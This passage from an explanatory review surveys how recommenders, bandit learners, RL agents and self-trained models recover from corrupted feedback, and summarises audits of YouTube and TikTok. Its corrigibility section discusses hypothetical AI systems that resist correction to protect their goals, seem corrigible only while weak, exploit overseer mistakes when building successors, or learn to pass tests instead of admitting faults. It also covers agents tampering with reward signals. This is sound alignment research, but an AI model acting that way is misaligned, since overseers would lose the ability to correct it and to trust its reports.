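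If δ is positive, interest in an item tends to rise when it is above zero and fall when it is below. Jiang and colleagues prove that under fairly general conditions of this kind, interest grows or falls without limit if the recommender keeps showing the item. Zero is then the boundary between two basins. If δ is 0.005 and a manipulator raises someone's interest from −0.2 to 0.2, that interest will almost certainly keep rising with further exposure.

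When δ is negative, as when people tire of what they click on, interest tends to return toward zero. Jiang and colleagues drew each item's δ at random between −0.01 and 0.01, so about half of their simulated items behaved this way. They state that interest in every item moves to an extreme and stays there, but their theorem supports this only for the other half.

A simulation tested several recommenders on one user and 100 items for 5,000 steps, with five recommendations per step. All except a random recommender soon concentrated on a handful of items. A recommender that was given the user's exact interests made those interests drift faster than two that estimated them from clicks, so better predictions made the problem worse. Adding a little noise to the exact recommender's rankings sped up the drift further, because the noise introduced items that were more strongly self-reinforcing. Larger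 amounts of noise slowed the drift.

Exploration therefore affects the two kinds of drift differently. It corrects a recommender's mistaken estimate of an item, but showing the item more often may also change the user.

Adding new items helped more because it limited how often the user saw any one item. When the pool grew in proportion to the square root of time, the drift stopped under random recommendations and nearly stopped under UCB. Thompson sampling, another learning method, needed five new items at every step. The recommender that knew the user's interests caused runaway drift at every growth rate. In this model, interest in an item stays the same once the recommender stops showing it, so new items can halt the drift but not reverse it.

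### What simulated recommenders show

*How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) compared training a recommender once with training it repeatedly. The simulation had 100 users with fixed preferences, and ten new items arrived in each round. In one version, the recommender trained once after 50 rounds and then ran for another 50. In the other, it started after ten rounds and retrained in each of the next 90.

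One study of a recommender system measured how much each user's choices overlapped with those of the most similar user, and compared this with the overlap under ideal recommendations. When the system was trained only once, the overlap rose slightly above the ideal level and then returned to it, probably because users ran out of recommended items and moved on to new ones. When the system was retrained repeatedly, the excess overlap kept growing without making users better off. Because users' preferences never changed, the recommender must have caused the excess. In a preliminary test, reweighting the training data to offset the recommender's influence reduced the overlap and improved users' outcomes.

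In *Feedback Loop and Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems*, Mansoury, Abdollahpouri and colleagues (2020) started from about a million real ratings of 3,706 films by 6,040 people. Over 20 rounds, three recommenders suggested increasingly popular films and covered less of the catalog. Recorded tastes moved away from their starting point, more so for women (28% of users) than for men.

Mansoury and colleagues point out that only the recorded tastes changed. Their simulated users picked films by their position in the list, and those films were added to the users' profiles, so the profiles would have drifted toward the recommendations whatever the users actually liked. This matters for recovery because the next model would learn from the distorted profiles even if the users had not changed.

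The simulations by Barlacchi and colleagues are more realistic, with eight recommenders, repeat purchases and two years of monthly retraining. They used records from 1,021 Amazon customers and 366 listeners on the music service Last.fm. On Amazon, one recommender raised the Gini coefficient of demand, a measure of inequality from 0 to 1, from 0.71 when nobody followed its suggestions to 0.95 when everybody did. The changes were much milder on Last.fm, where a simple method, which recommends items similar to a user's past choices, directed more listening to obscure artists. Concentration grew more slowly over time, which suggests it was approaching a limit.

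Individual variety fell over the two years at every tested rate of following recommendations, including zero, so the recommenders can't be the whole explanation. When simulated users chose for themselves, 40% of their candidates were generally popular items and 40% were their own past favorites, so some narrowing was built into the simulation.

The most consistent result across these simulations is that retraining on recommended choices tends to concentrate attention, though how much depends on the recommender and the market. The predictions about tastes depend much more on what the researchers assumed about people. None of the three studies added manipulated data and then removed it. A direct test of recovery would start two copies of a simulation from the same point, add manipulated data to one for a few months, then stop and see whether the two became similar again.

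Recommenders that use language models have another possible source of drift. The language model can invent details when it writes user profiles or item descriptions. If these details affect what people see, later training data may appear to support them.

#### Users who push back

In Jiang and colleagues' model, nothing pulls users back to their original interests. Mollabagher and Naghizadeh (2025), in *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems*, assume the opposite. When people click, their new opinion is a weighted average of their original opinion, their contacts' current opinions and the recommendation. When they don't, the average leaves out the recommendation. "Reactive" users cut their probability of clicking by a constant factor whenever they notice that their opinion has moved too far from the original.

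If someone has no contacts, their current opinion takes the contacts' place in the average. In this example, their original opinion is 0, every recommendation is 1, and the weights are 0.3 for the original opinion, 0.2 for the current one and 0.5 for the recommendation. If they always click, their opinion settles at 0.625. If they then stop clicking, 40% of the drift remains after each step, so their opinion falls to 0.25, then 0.1, then 0.04.

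Mollabagher and Naghizadeh prove that if constant clicking would push a reactive user past their tolerance, the user's probability of clicking eventually falls to zero. Without social influence, the user's opinion then returns to where it started. But if all the same user's contacts keep clicking and their opinions stay at 0.625, the user's opinion ends up at 0.25, so 40% of the drift remains even though the user no longer clicks on anything.

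This recovery follows from the assumed pull toward the user's original opinion, and it also requires the user to stop engaging with the recommendations. If they kept clicking at a constant rate, some of the drift would remain for as long as the recommendations stayed the same.

A recommender's effect can also depend on users' initial opinions. Davidson and Ye (2025), in *Modelling the Closed Loop Dynamics Between a Social Media Recommender System*, simulated users who could like, dislike or ignore videos and who watched them for varying lengths of time. A population with mostly neutral opinions was more prone to polarization than one that was already polarized, which the recommender did not polarize further. Giving more weight to content that was popular with all users reduced polarization. Favoring popular items, which concentrates demand in a shop, may therefore help keep users' opinions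 from diverging.

### Models trained on their own output

Language models increasingly learn from text that earlier models wrote. The best-known warning came from Shumailov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each later model on the previous one's output. Quality declined over the generations, but much less when they kept 10% of the original data in each round. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (Gerstgrasser et al., 2024) found that models got steadily worse when new model-written text replaced the old data, but that errors stayed bounded when the new text was added to the old data.

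Replacing the training data each round works much like the voter model. Suppose a word makes up one in every 1,000 words of the original text, and each model learns only from 1,000 words that the previous one generated. The word has a 37% chance of being missing from the first generated sample. If it is, a model that only copies frequencies can never produce it again. Common words are safer at first, but their frequencies also drift.

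The advantage of accumulation is easiest to see when the model learns a single number, such as the average length of a sentence. In each round, it estimates the average from its data and generates a new batch of sentences with that average, plus some random error. If each batch replaces the last, the errors add up, and after 100 rounds the typical error is ten times what it was after the first. If the batches accumulate, the error in batch t changes the overall average by only 1/t of its size. The variance is then at most

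1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … = π²/6

times its value after the first round, so the typical error never grows by more than 28%. Gerstgrasser and colleagues prove a bound with the same factor for linear regression.

But accumulating data doesn't undo corruption. Suppose someone manipulates the tenth batch so that its sentences are 10 words too long on average. If each batch replaces the last, the model's average rises by 10 words. If the batches accumulate, it rises by one word. In both cases the average then stays there, apart from random error, because all later sentences come from a model that has already shifted. The original data remain in the collection, but they make up a shrinking share of it and don't bring the average back down.

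A system recovers only if honest data keeps a fixed share of its training set. If 10% of each round's data comes from the original source and the rest from the latest model, the original data acts as an anchor with k = 0.1, and the error halves about every 7 rounds. With more complicated models, the anchor must also outweigh any errors that training amplifies. *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023) describes a proof that generative models retrained on their own output converge if the share of generated data is small enough.

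An anchor of old data pulls the model toward the world as it was when the data was collected, so it also counteracts any genuine changes in language or taste since then. Fresh data from people who haven't used the system would avoid this, but such people become harder to find as more people use it.

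## Can a learner correct itself when its feedback is corrupted?

The retraining methods described so far assume that their data is accurate. Designers can instead assume that some of the feedback is false and look for a learning rule that recovers anyway. Researchers understand this best for the *bandit* problem, in which a learner repeatedly chooses among several options and sees only the reward of the one it chose. Systems that pick one ad per page view and apps that recommend one restaurant at a time both face this problem.

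### When the false feedback runs out

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme (2018), in *Stochastic bandits robust to adversarial corruptions*, had click fraud and fake reviews in mind. In their model, each option has a fixed average reward between 0 and 1, but a manipulator can change what the learner sees. The total corruption is

C = the sum, over all rounds, of the largest change made to any option's reward in that round.

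Turning a good review into a bad one uses at most 1 unit of the budget, so a budget of C = 50 allows at least 50 such changes, whenever they happen.

*Regret* is the reward a learner loses over T rounds compared with always choosing the best option. If regret grows only with C and the logarithm of T, the learner recovers, making mistakes less and less often after the corruption stops. If regret keeps growing in proportion to T, the learner is stuck with a bad choice.

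Standard algorithms can fail to recover from corrupted feedback. Active arm elimination, for example, tries every option in turn and permanently drops any that looks clearly worse than another. It decides from fairly few early observations, so a small amount of corruption can make it drop the best option, and it will never collect the evidence that would reverse the mistake. Lykouris and colleagues warn that UCB is vulnerable too, although its bonus for little-tested items was enough to rescue the buried video in the earlier example.

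#### A slandered restaurant

Suppose restaurant A pleases 80% of diners and restaurant B pleases 60%. B has a long and accurate record. A has ten honest reviews, eight of them good. A competitor then adds ten fake bad reviews and stops, which lowers A's recorded rate to 8 out of 20, or 40%.

A greedy learner, which always recommends the restaurant with the better record, now sends everyone to B. Another learner sends one diner in 20 to whichever restaurant has the worse record. On average, A's record matches B's after 20 more honest reviews, which takes 400 diners. The table shows how many more diners each learner disappoints than sending everyone to A would.

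| Diners since the attack | Greedy learner | Learner that explores |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 80 | 76 |
| 1,000 | 200 | 82 |
| 10,000 | 2,000 | 172 |
| 100,000 | 20,000 | 1,072 |

Each additional fake review would take three more honest reviews to offset, which would require 60 more diners, about 11 of whom would be disappointed unnecessarily. The exploring learner's loss therefore grows in proportion to the number of fakes, but the learner always recovers.

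Exploring at a fixed rate is wasteful, though, because long after the attack this learner still sends one diner in 20 to the worse restaurant. Under a better rule, the learner would explore less as uncorrupted evidence accumulates, but never stop completely.

### How robust learners recover

Lykouris and colleagues run several copies of the elimination algorithm side by side. Two copies are enough if the total corruption, C, is known to be at most 100. The learner uses the slow copy in a random 1% of rounds and the fast copy in the rest, so the slow copy receives only about one unit of corruption on average, too little to mislead it. Whenever the slow copy eliminates an option, the fast copy must eliminate it too. If the fast copy has wrongly eliminated the best option, it eventually runs out of options, and the learner then chooses from those the slow copy has not eliminated.

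When C is unknown, the learner runs about log T copies and uses each half as often as the one before. At least one copy is slow enough to tolerate whatever corruption occurs.

Gupta, Koren and Talwar (2019), in *Better Algorithms for Stochastic Bandits with Adversarial Corruptions*, found a simpler method that never drops an option for good. Their algorithm, BARBAR, works in epochs, each roughly four times as long as the last. In each epoch it tries an option about

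constant / (estimated gap)²

times, where the gap is how much worse the option looks than the best one. An option that seems worse by 0.5 gets 4 times the constant, and one that seems worse by 0.2 gets 25 times. If the estimate stays the same, so does the number of tries, and because the epochs keep getting longer, the option's share of all choices falls to about a quarter each time.

BARBAR estimates the gaps using only data from the previous epoch, and it keeps trying every option. False data can still affect later epochs by changing how often the algorithm tries each option, but in Gupta and colleagues' proof, the allowance for any one epoch's corruption shrinks by a factor of eight with each later epoch.

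*A Near-optimal, Scalable and Corruption-tolerant Framework for Stochastic Bandits* (Hu and Chen, 2025) improves on this by fixing the epoch lengths in advance, so that a manipulator can't influence them as it can in BARBAR. The table compares the three guarantees for K = 10 options, C = 50 and a regret of 100 without corruption. It omits constants and logarithms, which can be large, so only how the totals grow is meaningful.

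| Algorithm | Regret grows as | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lykouris and colleagues | K × C × honest regret | 50,000 |
| Gupta and colleagues | K × C + honest regret | 600 |
| Hu and Chen | C + honest regret | 150 |

*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) reaches the same kind of guarantee as Hu and Chen by a different method. There is little room for improvement. Lykouris and colleagues illustrate why with two options, one that always gives a reward of 1 and one that always gives 0. If a manipulator makes them look identical for C rounds, any learner can only guess between them, and it loses C/2 in reward on average.

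Hu and Chen also studied learners that can change their behavior only a few times, such as a model that a company retrains once a month. With M batches of data and T rounds, the corruption term in their guarantee grows from C to C × T^(1/(M+3)). Over a million rounds, the added factor is about 10 with three batches and about 3 with nine. When several learners share what they observe, each one's corruption term is C divided by the number of learners.

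All these guarantees assume the corruption, C, is small compared with the number of rounds, T. If a manipulator falsifies 5% of the feedback forever, C grows in proportion to T, and the regret may too. The guarantees also assume the options don't change. They cover only drift in the learner, not in its users.

### When the feedback is always wrong in the same place

Suppose a household robot's reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and shows the maximum reward. Exploration does not help the robot correct this error, because it gets the same false reading each time it returns to the shower.

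The example comes from Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In reinforcement learning, an agent moves between states by taking actions and learns to collect as much reward as it can. Everitt and colleagues give each state s a true reward between 0 and 1 and a corruption function F_s, so that

observed reward = F_s(true reward).

The corruption function F_s leaves the true reward unchanged in an honest state, but turns every true reward into 1 in the shower. The agent knows neither the true rewards nor the corruption functions.

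#### Why the agent may never find out

Everitt and colleagues prove that without further assumptions, the agent can't learn the true rewards. Any world has a mirror image in which a true reward of r becomes 1 − r and the corruption functions change so that every observed reward stays the same. The agent therefore behaves the same way in both worlds, and if its true reward averages 0.9 per step in one, it averages 0.1 in the other.

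Either the robot's readings for showering are false and baking cakes is worthwhile, or its readings for baking cakes are false. The robot can't tell which from anything it observes. The theorem states that any agent's worst-case regret is at least half the worst-case regret of the worst possible agent.

An agent can do badly even when few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues construct worlds in which the agent knows that at most two states are corrupt, can reach any state and stay there, and has many rewarding states to choose from. Its average regret per step still approaches 1 − 1/n, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. With ten such states, the regret approaches 0.9 out of a maximum of 1. This happens even if the agent treats the readings only as evidence about the true reward, rather than trying to maximize them.

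#### Asking from somewhere else

The problem is that each state is the only source of information about itself. If the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen whether showering is useful, the broken sensor in the shower would not affect the answer. Everitt and colleagues call feedback about one state that comes from another *decoupled* feedback.

Suppose there are two states, each with a true reward of 0 or 1, and at most one of them is corrupt. If each state gives a reading of only its own reward, and the readings are 0 and 1, the agent can't tell whether the true rewards are 0 and 0, 0 and 1, or 1 and 1. If each state instead gives readings of both rewards, and both states give 0 and 1, those must be the true rewards, because otherwise both states would have to be corrupt.

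More generally, if at most q states are corrupt, the agent can learn a state's true reward by observing it from either a state known to be safe or more than 2q different states. The agent can trust a report from a safe state. Without one, it can accept the reward that most of the reports agree on, because at most q of them can be false.

The proof guarantees that learning takes a finite time, but that time could be long. For a world with ten states, three actions and at most five steps on average between any two states, the bound is about 1.2 billion steps. An agent that explored sensibly would presumably need far fewer.

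The result depends on where the errors come from. It assumes that a corrupt state distorts all the feedback the agent receives there, which reasonably describes a broken sensor but not a supervisor who is wrong about showers wherever the robot asks. Everitt and colleagues say that such errors probably need different assumptions. The majority vote also requires sources that fail independently. If five websites have copied the same false claim, counting them as five separate sources will only make the agent more confident in it.

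*Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (2020) describes a training method in which the agent takes one action but asks for approval of another, sampled separately. If the action it takes interferes with the feedback, this affects the other action's rating, so tampering doesn't reliably raise its own rating.

#### Not aiming for the top

When no outside information is available, an agent can limit the damage by not aiming for the highest reward reading. Everitt and colleagues analyze *quantilization*, in which the agent visits every state, picks one at random from those with high readings, and stays there. If only a few of the high readings are false, it will probably pick a state whose reading is accurate.

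In worlds with enough rewarding states, the average regret is at most

1 − (1 − √(share of corrupt states))².

This is about 0.06 when 0.1% of states are corrupt, 0.19 when 1% are, and 0.53 when 10% are.

Ordinary random exploration doesn't protect an agent from corrupted feedback. Suppose an honest state has a true reward of 0.9, while a corrupt state shows a reward of 1 but has a true reward of 0. If one action leads to the honest state and 99 lead to the corrupt one, an agent that tries actions at random will nearly always end up in the corrupt state. Quantilization picks at random between the two states rather than among the 100 actions, so each state has a 50% chance. But an agent that picks the corrupt state stays there, so quantilization makes a bad outcome less likely but doesn't help the agent recover from one.

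### Would a system that accepts correction repair itself?

In all of these results the data are false but the learning rule is sound. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that even a system whose goals are slightly wrong could recover, provided that it is *corrigible*. By this he means that it helps people find and correct its mistakes, keeps them informed and leaves them in control. Christiano (2017), in *Corrigibility*, sets out the argument informally, and it has roughly five steps:

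1. Build an agent that acts on its overseer's short-term preferences. These include preferences about the agent itself, such as that it should turn off when asked.
2. The agent doesn't need a very accurate picture of the overseer to get this right. It is fairly easy to predict that people don't want to be misled and want the off switch to work, and a more capable agent should predict it better.
3. An agent with a slightly wrong picture of the overseer's preferences can still work out that the overseer would want the picture to improve.
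4. It will therefore help people correct it. If it builds a successor, it will try to give it the overseer's preferences and not its own distorted version of them.
5. Errors therefore shrink over time, as long as they are not so large that the agent stops being corrigible.

If this is right, corrigibility has a broad basin of attraction. Christiano compares AI development to walking along the bottom of a ravine rather than along a balance beam, because a small misstep leads back to the path.

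The argument depends mostly on the third and fourth steps. Most goals give an agent a reason to protect them, including any errors in them. Christiano excludes agents that accept correction only because it serves long-term values they share with the overseer, since even a slight difference in those values could make the two adversaries.

In *0. CAST*, Harms (2024) proposes making corrigibility an AI's only goal. He agrees that nearly corrigible systems would help people improve them, because such systems would not protect themselves from change. But he doubts that training a system to satisfy people's immediate preferences would make it corrigible in the first place.

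*A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (2022) discusses whether human values might have a basin of attraction too. If they do, a system that aimed at those values and narrowly missed might also be recoverable, which would weaken the argument for aiming at corrigibility instead.

#### How broad is the basin?

A variation on the error formula from the beginning makes the disagreement easier to see. Let e be the system's error, from 0 to 1. Correction removes a fraction k(1 − e) of it at each step, because a system that has drifted further cooperates less. Further learning adds a fraction g. The error then shrinks only if

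e < 1 − g/k.

With k = 0.2 and g = 0.05, the system recovers from any error below 0.75. If g rises to 0.15, it recovers only from errors below 0.25, and if g is 0.2 or more, it doesn't recover at all. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect k to be above zero, but a broad basin requires k to be well above g, and nobody has measured either for a real system.

### What if the correction is what broke?

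A bandit algorithm that never drops an option will keep retesting it, whatever the data show. A corrigible AI isn't guaranteed to keep accepting correction, because its willingness to do so is learned. If that willingness drifts, the AI becomes less receptive to the correction that is supposed to reverse the drift.

Gillen (2025), in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss*, gives examples from human psychology. Someone might behave well by imagining what a mentor would think, but only on matters where the mentor knows more. As the person learns, they eventually stop consulting the imaginary mentor. Someone can also behave acceptably out of habit until they examine the habit and decide they have no reason to continue it. In both cases, the person would have passed every test given before their behavior changed.

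Gillen's main objection concerns faults that tests can't detect. He imagines engineers who can test a cargo ship only on a lake but have to promise that it will survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear. They will soon fix the leaks. It is harder to predict the faults that won't appear on the lake, and he thinks we lack the theory to do that for AI systems.

Suppose a system has 100 faults, tests can detect 80 of them, and each round of work fixes half of the detectable faults that remain. After five rounds, two or three detectable faults are left, so test results have improved by about 97%. But the 20 undetectable faults also remain, and the tests now provide little evidence to guide further work. For the undetectable faults, k is zero, so any positive g makes them worse.

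Training can also select against the disposition. Gillen points out that the easiest way to remove bad behavior is to train against examples of it, which may fix the cause or may only teach the system to pass the test. Suppose that 90% of the time a system admits its faults, and that each round of training multiplies the odds of admitting them by 0.9, because admissions earn slightly worse ratings. After about 21 rounds it admits them only half the time. (How strongly training makes real language models seek high ratings is a question for experiments.)

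#### Who is doing the correcting?

The argument also depends on the overseer having sound judgment. A system that helps design its successor might benefit if the overseer overlooks something, which gives it a reason to allow or even encourage the mistake. Harms proposes to prevent this by making the system averse to manipulating people. But if the overseer has already been misled, accepting correction moves the system toward the overseer's mistaken view.

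Manipulators can also pose as overseers. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of AI agents, distinguishes a corrigible agent, which defers to people with legitimate authority, from a submissive one, which follows any instruction. According to the survey, building agents that accept legitimate correction but refuse to be misused is an unsolved problem. This may be the most immediate difficulty for systems that learn from the public. Making a system easier to correct also makes it easier to corrupt, unless it can distinguish legitimate correction from manipulation.

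#### Can problems surface in time?

Christiano accepts that some small changes would push a system out of the basin of corrigibility, and that learned corrigibility can fail in unfamiliar situations, so it needs other safeguards alongside it. The researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky has argued that an AI might seem corrigible while it is weaker than people, then apply the same principle in an extreme way once it is smarter. Christiano replies that corrigibility would shape how the AI reasons rather than being a rule it could reconsider later.

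In the comments on Gillen's essay, a reader asked why a system could not notice an emerging problem and report it while still wanting help. Gillen agreed that this could happen with gradual changes, such as an AI coming to know more than its overseer, but he expects many changes to be too sudden. He argued that someone who realizes they don't endorse a habit usually goes through the transition quickly. The reader answered that people often take years to change a habit, and that those who lose their religious faith often do so in stages, with suspicions along the way. Gillen accepted the comparison with faith and added that a pastor who notices the doubts can sometimes redirect them.

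Researchers could address this disagreement by giving a model a flaw that grows slowly and recording whether it reports the flaw before it starts resisting correction.

Formal work has so far addressed a narrower question, which is how much harm small learning errors can do. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) proposes a small set of separately learned values that make an agent corrigible, including when it creates copies of itself. If the agent learns each value with only a small error and plans almost optimally, the probability that it violates any safety criterion stays below a fixed bound. The guarantee doesn't require the errors to shrink, as they would in a basin of attraction. It also depends on the errors being small to begin with, which is hard to check if the feedback used to measure them is corrupted too.

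## How fast do real recommenders forget a corrupted history?

The proofs about bandit algorithms apply to learners whose rules are known. YouTube and TikTok publish few details of their recommendation algorithms, so researchers audit them from outside. Automated accounts watch one kind of video until their recommendations change, then switch to something else and record what the platform suggests next. The early viewing simulates a corrupted history, like one left by someone who hijacked the account for a while.

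*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2024) measured YouTube's *forgetting time*, the number of new videos an account has to watch before its recommendations look like those of a moderate viewer with no far-right history. Several bots first watch identical videos, so YouTube has the same data on each of them. The bots then behave differently, and later differences in their recommendations come from that behavior, apart from some randomness in YouTube's suggestions.

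### Far-right histories on YouTube

The bots copied real people's YouTube viewing. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had browsing records from October 2021 to December 2022 for a panel of 87,988 Americans. From the 4,583 panelists who had watched at least 140 YouTube videos, they drew 24,871 sequences of 120 videos and grouped them by the kind of news they contained. Far-right channels dominated about 1% of these sequences.

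For the forgetting test, the researchers chose 44 far-right viewers. For each viewer, one bot watched 30 videos from the viewer's history and another watched 120. Each bot then switched to the history of someone who watched mostly moderate, mainstream news. The long-history bot was still watching far-right videos while the short-history bot watched its first 90 moderate ones, so it served as the control. After the long-history bot switched too, the researchers could compare how quickly the effects of the two histories faded. They repeated the test about three times per viewer, and the bots watched 45,435 videos in all.

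Recommendations in the sidebar, beside the video that is playing, matched a moderate viewer's within about 30 videos. Far-right videos disappeared from the sidebar after 30 to 40, and a history four times as long did not change the speed.

The homepage changed more slowly. After the short history, its average political slant was also close to neutral by about the 30th video, but a few far-right videos still appeared after 90 videos. After the long history, the slant was still falling when the test ended, 120 videos after the switch.

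### Why the homepage is slower

YouTube's sidebar suggestions can depend on the video on screen. In *How to Train Your YouTube Recommender to Avoid Unwanted Videos*, Liu, Wu and Resnick (2023) separated this effect from that of watch history by loading the same video at three points: before their bots had any history, after the bots had watched 40 videos on one topic, and after the bots had tried to remove that topic from their recommendations. For one set of left-wing political videos, 41% of sidebar suggestions were on the same topic at the start and 42% after the 40 videos. The share rose significantly for two of the other three topics, but none of the attempts to remove a topic significantly changed the sidebar.

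Much of the sidebar's quick forgetting therefore probably happens because the viewer is now watching something else. That doesn't explain all of it, because Hosseinmardi and colleagues' bots had to watch about 30 moderate videos, rather than just one, before the sidebar settled.

The homepage has no current video to base recommendations on, so it has to rely more on the account's history. YouTube doesn't publish how it weighs that history, but a simple model produces the same pattern. In this model, a watched video's weight halves with every 30 videos watched after it. The table shows the share of the total weight that the far-right videos would still have.

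| Moderate videos since the switch | After 30 far-right videos | After 120 far-right videos |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 33% | 48% |
| 60 | 14% | 24% |
| 90 | 7% | 12% |
| 120 | 3% | 6% |

A longer history retains more influence, but the difference is limited because the oldest videos have already lost most of their weight. If old videos never lost weight, the figures after 90 moderate videos would be 25% and 57%.

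### From conspiracy theories to debunking

In *An Audit of Misinformation Filter Bubbles on YouTube*, Tomlein, Pecher and colleagues (2021) tried to correct the account with opposing videos. In March 2021, their bots watched 40 videos promoting a conspiracy theory and then 40 debunking it, for up to 30 minutes each, with ten runs for each of five topics. People labeled 2,914 of the videos that YouTube showed the bots. In *Auditing YouTube's Recommendation Algorithm for Misinformation Filter Bubbles*, Srba, Moro and colleagues (2022) then trained a classifier to label most of the rest, which let them analyze the homepage as well.

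Each score below is an average that counts a promoting video as 1, a debunking video as −1 and anything else as 0. Each cell gives the scores at the start, after the promoting videos and after the debunking ones.

| Topic | Sidebar | Homepage |
|---|---|---|
| 9/11 | 0.10 → 0.42 → 0.07 | −0.15 → 0.03 → 0.00 |
| Chemtrails | 0.00 → 0.05 → −0.15 | −0.23 → −0.06 → −0.40 |
| Flat earth | −0.17 → −0.06 → −0.47 | −0.11 → −0.06 → −0.38 |
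| Moon landing | −0.20 → −0.40 → −0.42 | −0.15 → −0.15 → −0.34 |
| Vaccines | −0.10 → 0.04 → −0.37 | −0.22 → −0.26 → −0.53 |

Watching conspiracy videos made sidebar recommendations significantly worse only for 9/11 and vaccines, and homepage recommendations only for 9/11 and chemtrails. No bubble formed around the moon landing on either page, and search results didn't get significantly worse for any topic.

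Correction failed most clearly on the homepages of accounts that had watched 9/11 conspiracy videos. Videos promoting misinformation rose from 3% to 19% of homepage recommendations, and watching 40 debunking videos reduced them only to 15%. In the same accounts' sidebars, the share rose from 14% to 43% and then fell to 13%. Srba and colleagues observed that 9/11 videos led to misinformation on other topics. That may be why the homepages didn't recover, since watching videos that debunk 9/11 theories would probably do little to stop YouTube from recommending misinformation about something else.

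In the vaccine runs, the correction overshot, with debunking videos rising from 25% of the homepage at the start to 57% by the end. This isn't recovery in the sense used here, because the bots had switched from one unusual set of videos to another. Hosseinmardi and colleagues came closer to testing recovery by switching to an ordinary moderate viewer's history.

Srba and colleagues also tracked the changes video by video. Debunking suggestions on both the homepage and the sidebar jumped as soon as the bots had watched one debunking video, while suggestions of videos promoting misinformation declined gradually. New material can appear long before the old material has gone, so a user who notices it may conclude too early that the old history no longer affects recommendations.

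### Do the buttons work?

Users can also tell a platform directly that they don't want something. Liu and colleagues tested several methods for this in August 2022, using 139 bots and four topics: the alt-right, antitheism, the political left and the political right. Watching 40 videos on a topic raised its share of the homepage from 2–11% to 20–37%. Each bot then used one of these methods 40 times.

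Real users had much less success than the bots. In Mozilla's *Does This Button Work?*, 22,722 volunteers shared data on how they used YouTube's controls. The table gives the average fall in the unwanted topic's share of the homepage for the bots, and the proportion of bad recommendations each control prevented for the volunteers.

| Action | Liu and colleagues' bots | Mozilla's volunteers |
|---|---|---|
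| Click "Not interested" | 88% | 11% |
| Delete from watch history | 77% | 29% |
| Click "Don't recommend channel" | 49% | 43% |
| Dislike | 30–45% | 12% |
| Watch neutral news | 38% | not tested |
| Only refresh the homepage | rose by 32% | not tested |

(With five bots per remedy and topic, the smaller differences in the bots' column mean little, and the 32% rise was not significant.)

The two columns measure different things, but that doesn't fully explain the gap between 88% and 11%. The bots pressed "Not interested" on one topic whenever it appeared and did nothing else. Mozilla's volunteers rejected whatever annoyed them and otherwise used YouTube normally, so they may have kept watching similar videos. Mozilla also found that bad recommendations resurfaced over time. YouTube replied, in a statement quoted by 9to5Google, that its controls deliberately don't filter out whole topics or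 viewpoints. The bots' results suggest that using the controls persistently enough can nearly filter out a topic, but 44% of the people Liu and colleagues surveyed didn't know the "Not interested" button existed.

Deleting the history, which removes the cause, usually worked. The bots that deleted 40 videos should have emptied their histories, and afterwards three of the four topics had fallen to 4% of the homepage or less. Antitheism still made up 24%, more than double its usual share at the start, but that was only 12 of 50 recommendations.

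YouTube's full reset seems reliable. Tomlein and colleagues watched five videos on each of a few topics, cleared everything, and found no trace of those topics on the homepage, in the sidebar or in search. Hosseinmardi and colleagues also reset accounts between runs and saw no sign of earlier topics. But a reset also deletes the genuine history, so the account starts over as a new one instead of returning to what it would have been without the corruption.

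### Newer audits of TikTok

All of these YouTube results describe the site between 2021 and 2023, and they may no longer hold. In *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok*, Mosnar, Tibensky and colleagues (2025) repeated earlier TikTok audits after more than three years, and many of the findings had changed. Following a creator had once influenced recommendations most, but by early 2025 how long people watched a video mattered more. Small changes in method, such as a different measure of personalization, could also reverse a result.

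Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, cloned TikTok accounts to make the mobile app easier to test. They recorded the data that one account sent to TikTok and replayed it from new accounts, which then received similarly personalized feeds. In one experiment, clones of an account that liked cooking videos each went through another 200 videos. Cooking videos made up 30.5% of the feed for clones that kept watching them, 16% for those that skipped them and 4.75% for those that watched them and then marked them "Not interested". That last share was statistically indistinguishable from the share for an account with no history.

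Kaplan and colleagues then ran 15 larger tests on cooking, fitness and sports betting. "Not interested" worked better than skipping in ten tests and about as well in the other five. After rejecting the topic for 200 videos, some accounts started watching it again. The researchers counted a relapse if these accounts then saw significantly more of the topic than accounts that kept rejecting it. Relapses occurred in 11 of the 15 tests after skipping and in five after "Not interested".

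These relapses don't prove that TikTok retained a record of the old interest. The accounts stopped rejecting the topic and also began watching it again, and TikTok might have responded the same way to a new account. A fairer comparison would be with a new account that started watching cooking videos on the same day. If the old account's feed filled with them faster, TikTok must have kept some of that account's history that was not visible in the feed.

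*Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026) tested whether a single day's searches have a lasting effect. In the first week of January 2026, 30 new accounts searched for phrases about depression or loneliness and watched 14 of the results. After that they stopped searching and scrolled through 40 videos a day. Mental-health videos reached about 45% of the feed for accounts that watched them at length, but only 11–13% for accounts that avoided them. For the accounts that avoided them, most of the drop came on the second day, and the share then stayed low but above zero.

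Jamie and colleagues interpret this remainder as a lasting trace of the first day. It may be, but every account in the study ran the searches, so we don't know how many mental-health videos TikTok would have shown them anyway. In Kaplan and colleagues' audit, even an account with no history was shown cooking videos 8.5% of the time. The avoiders also watched every video for about seven seconds before skipping, which TikTok may have counted as mild interest.

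#### When a feed forgets too much

TikTok can also drop an interest that the user still has. In *Algorithmic Audit of Personalisation Drift in Polarising Topics on TikTok*, Pecher, Tuna and colleagues (2026) had eight accounts search for and watch videos on each of four topics in September 2025. For the next 15 days, the accounts watched and liked any recommended video that matched their topic and opinion, as well as any cooking video.

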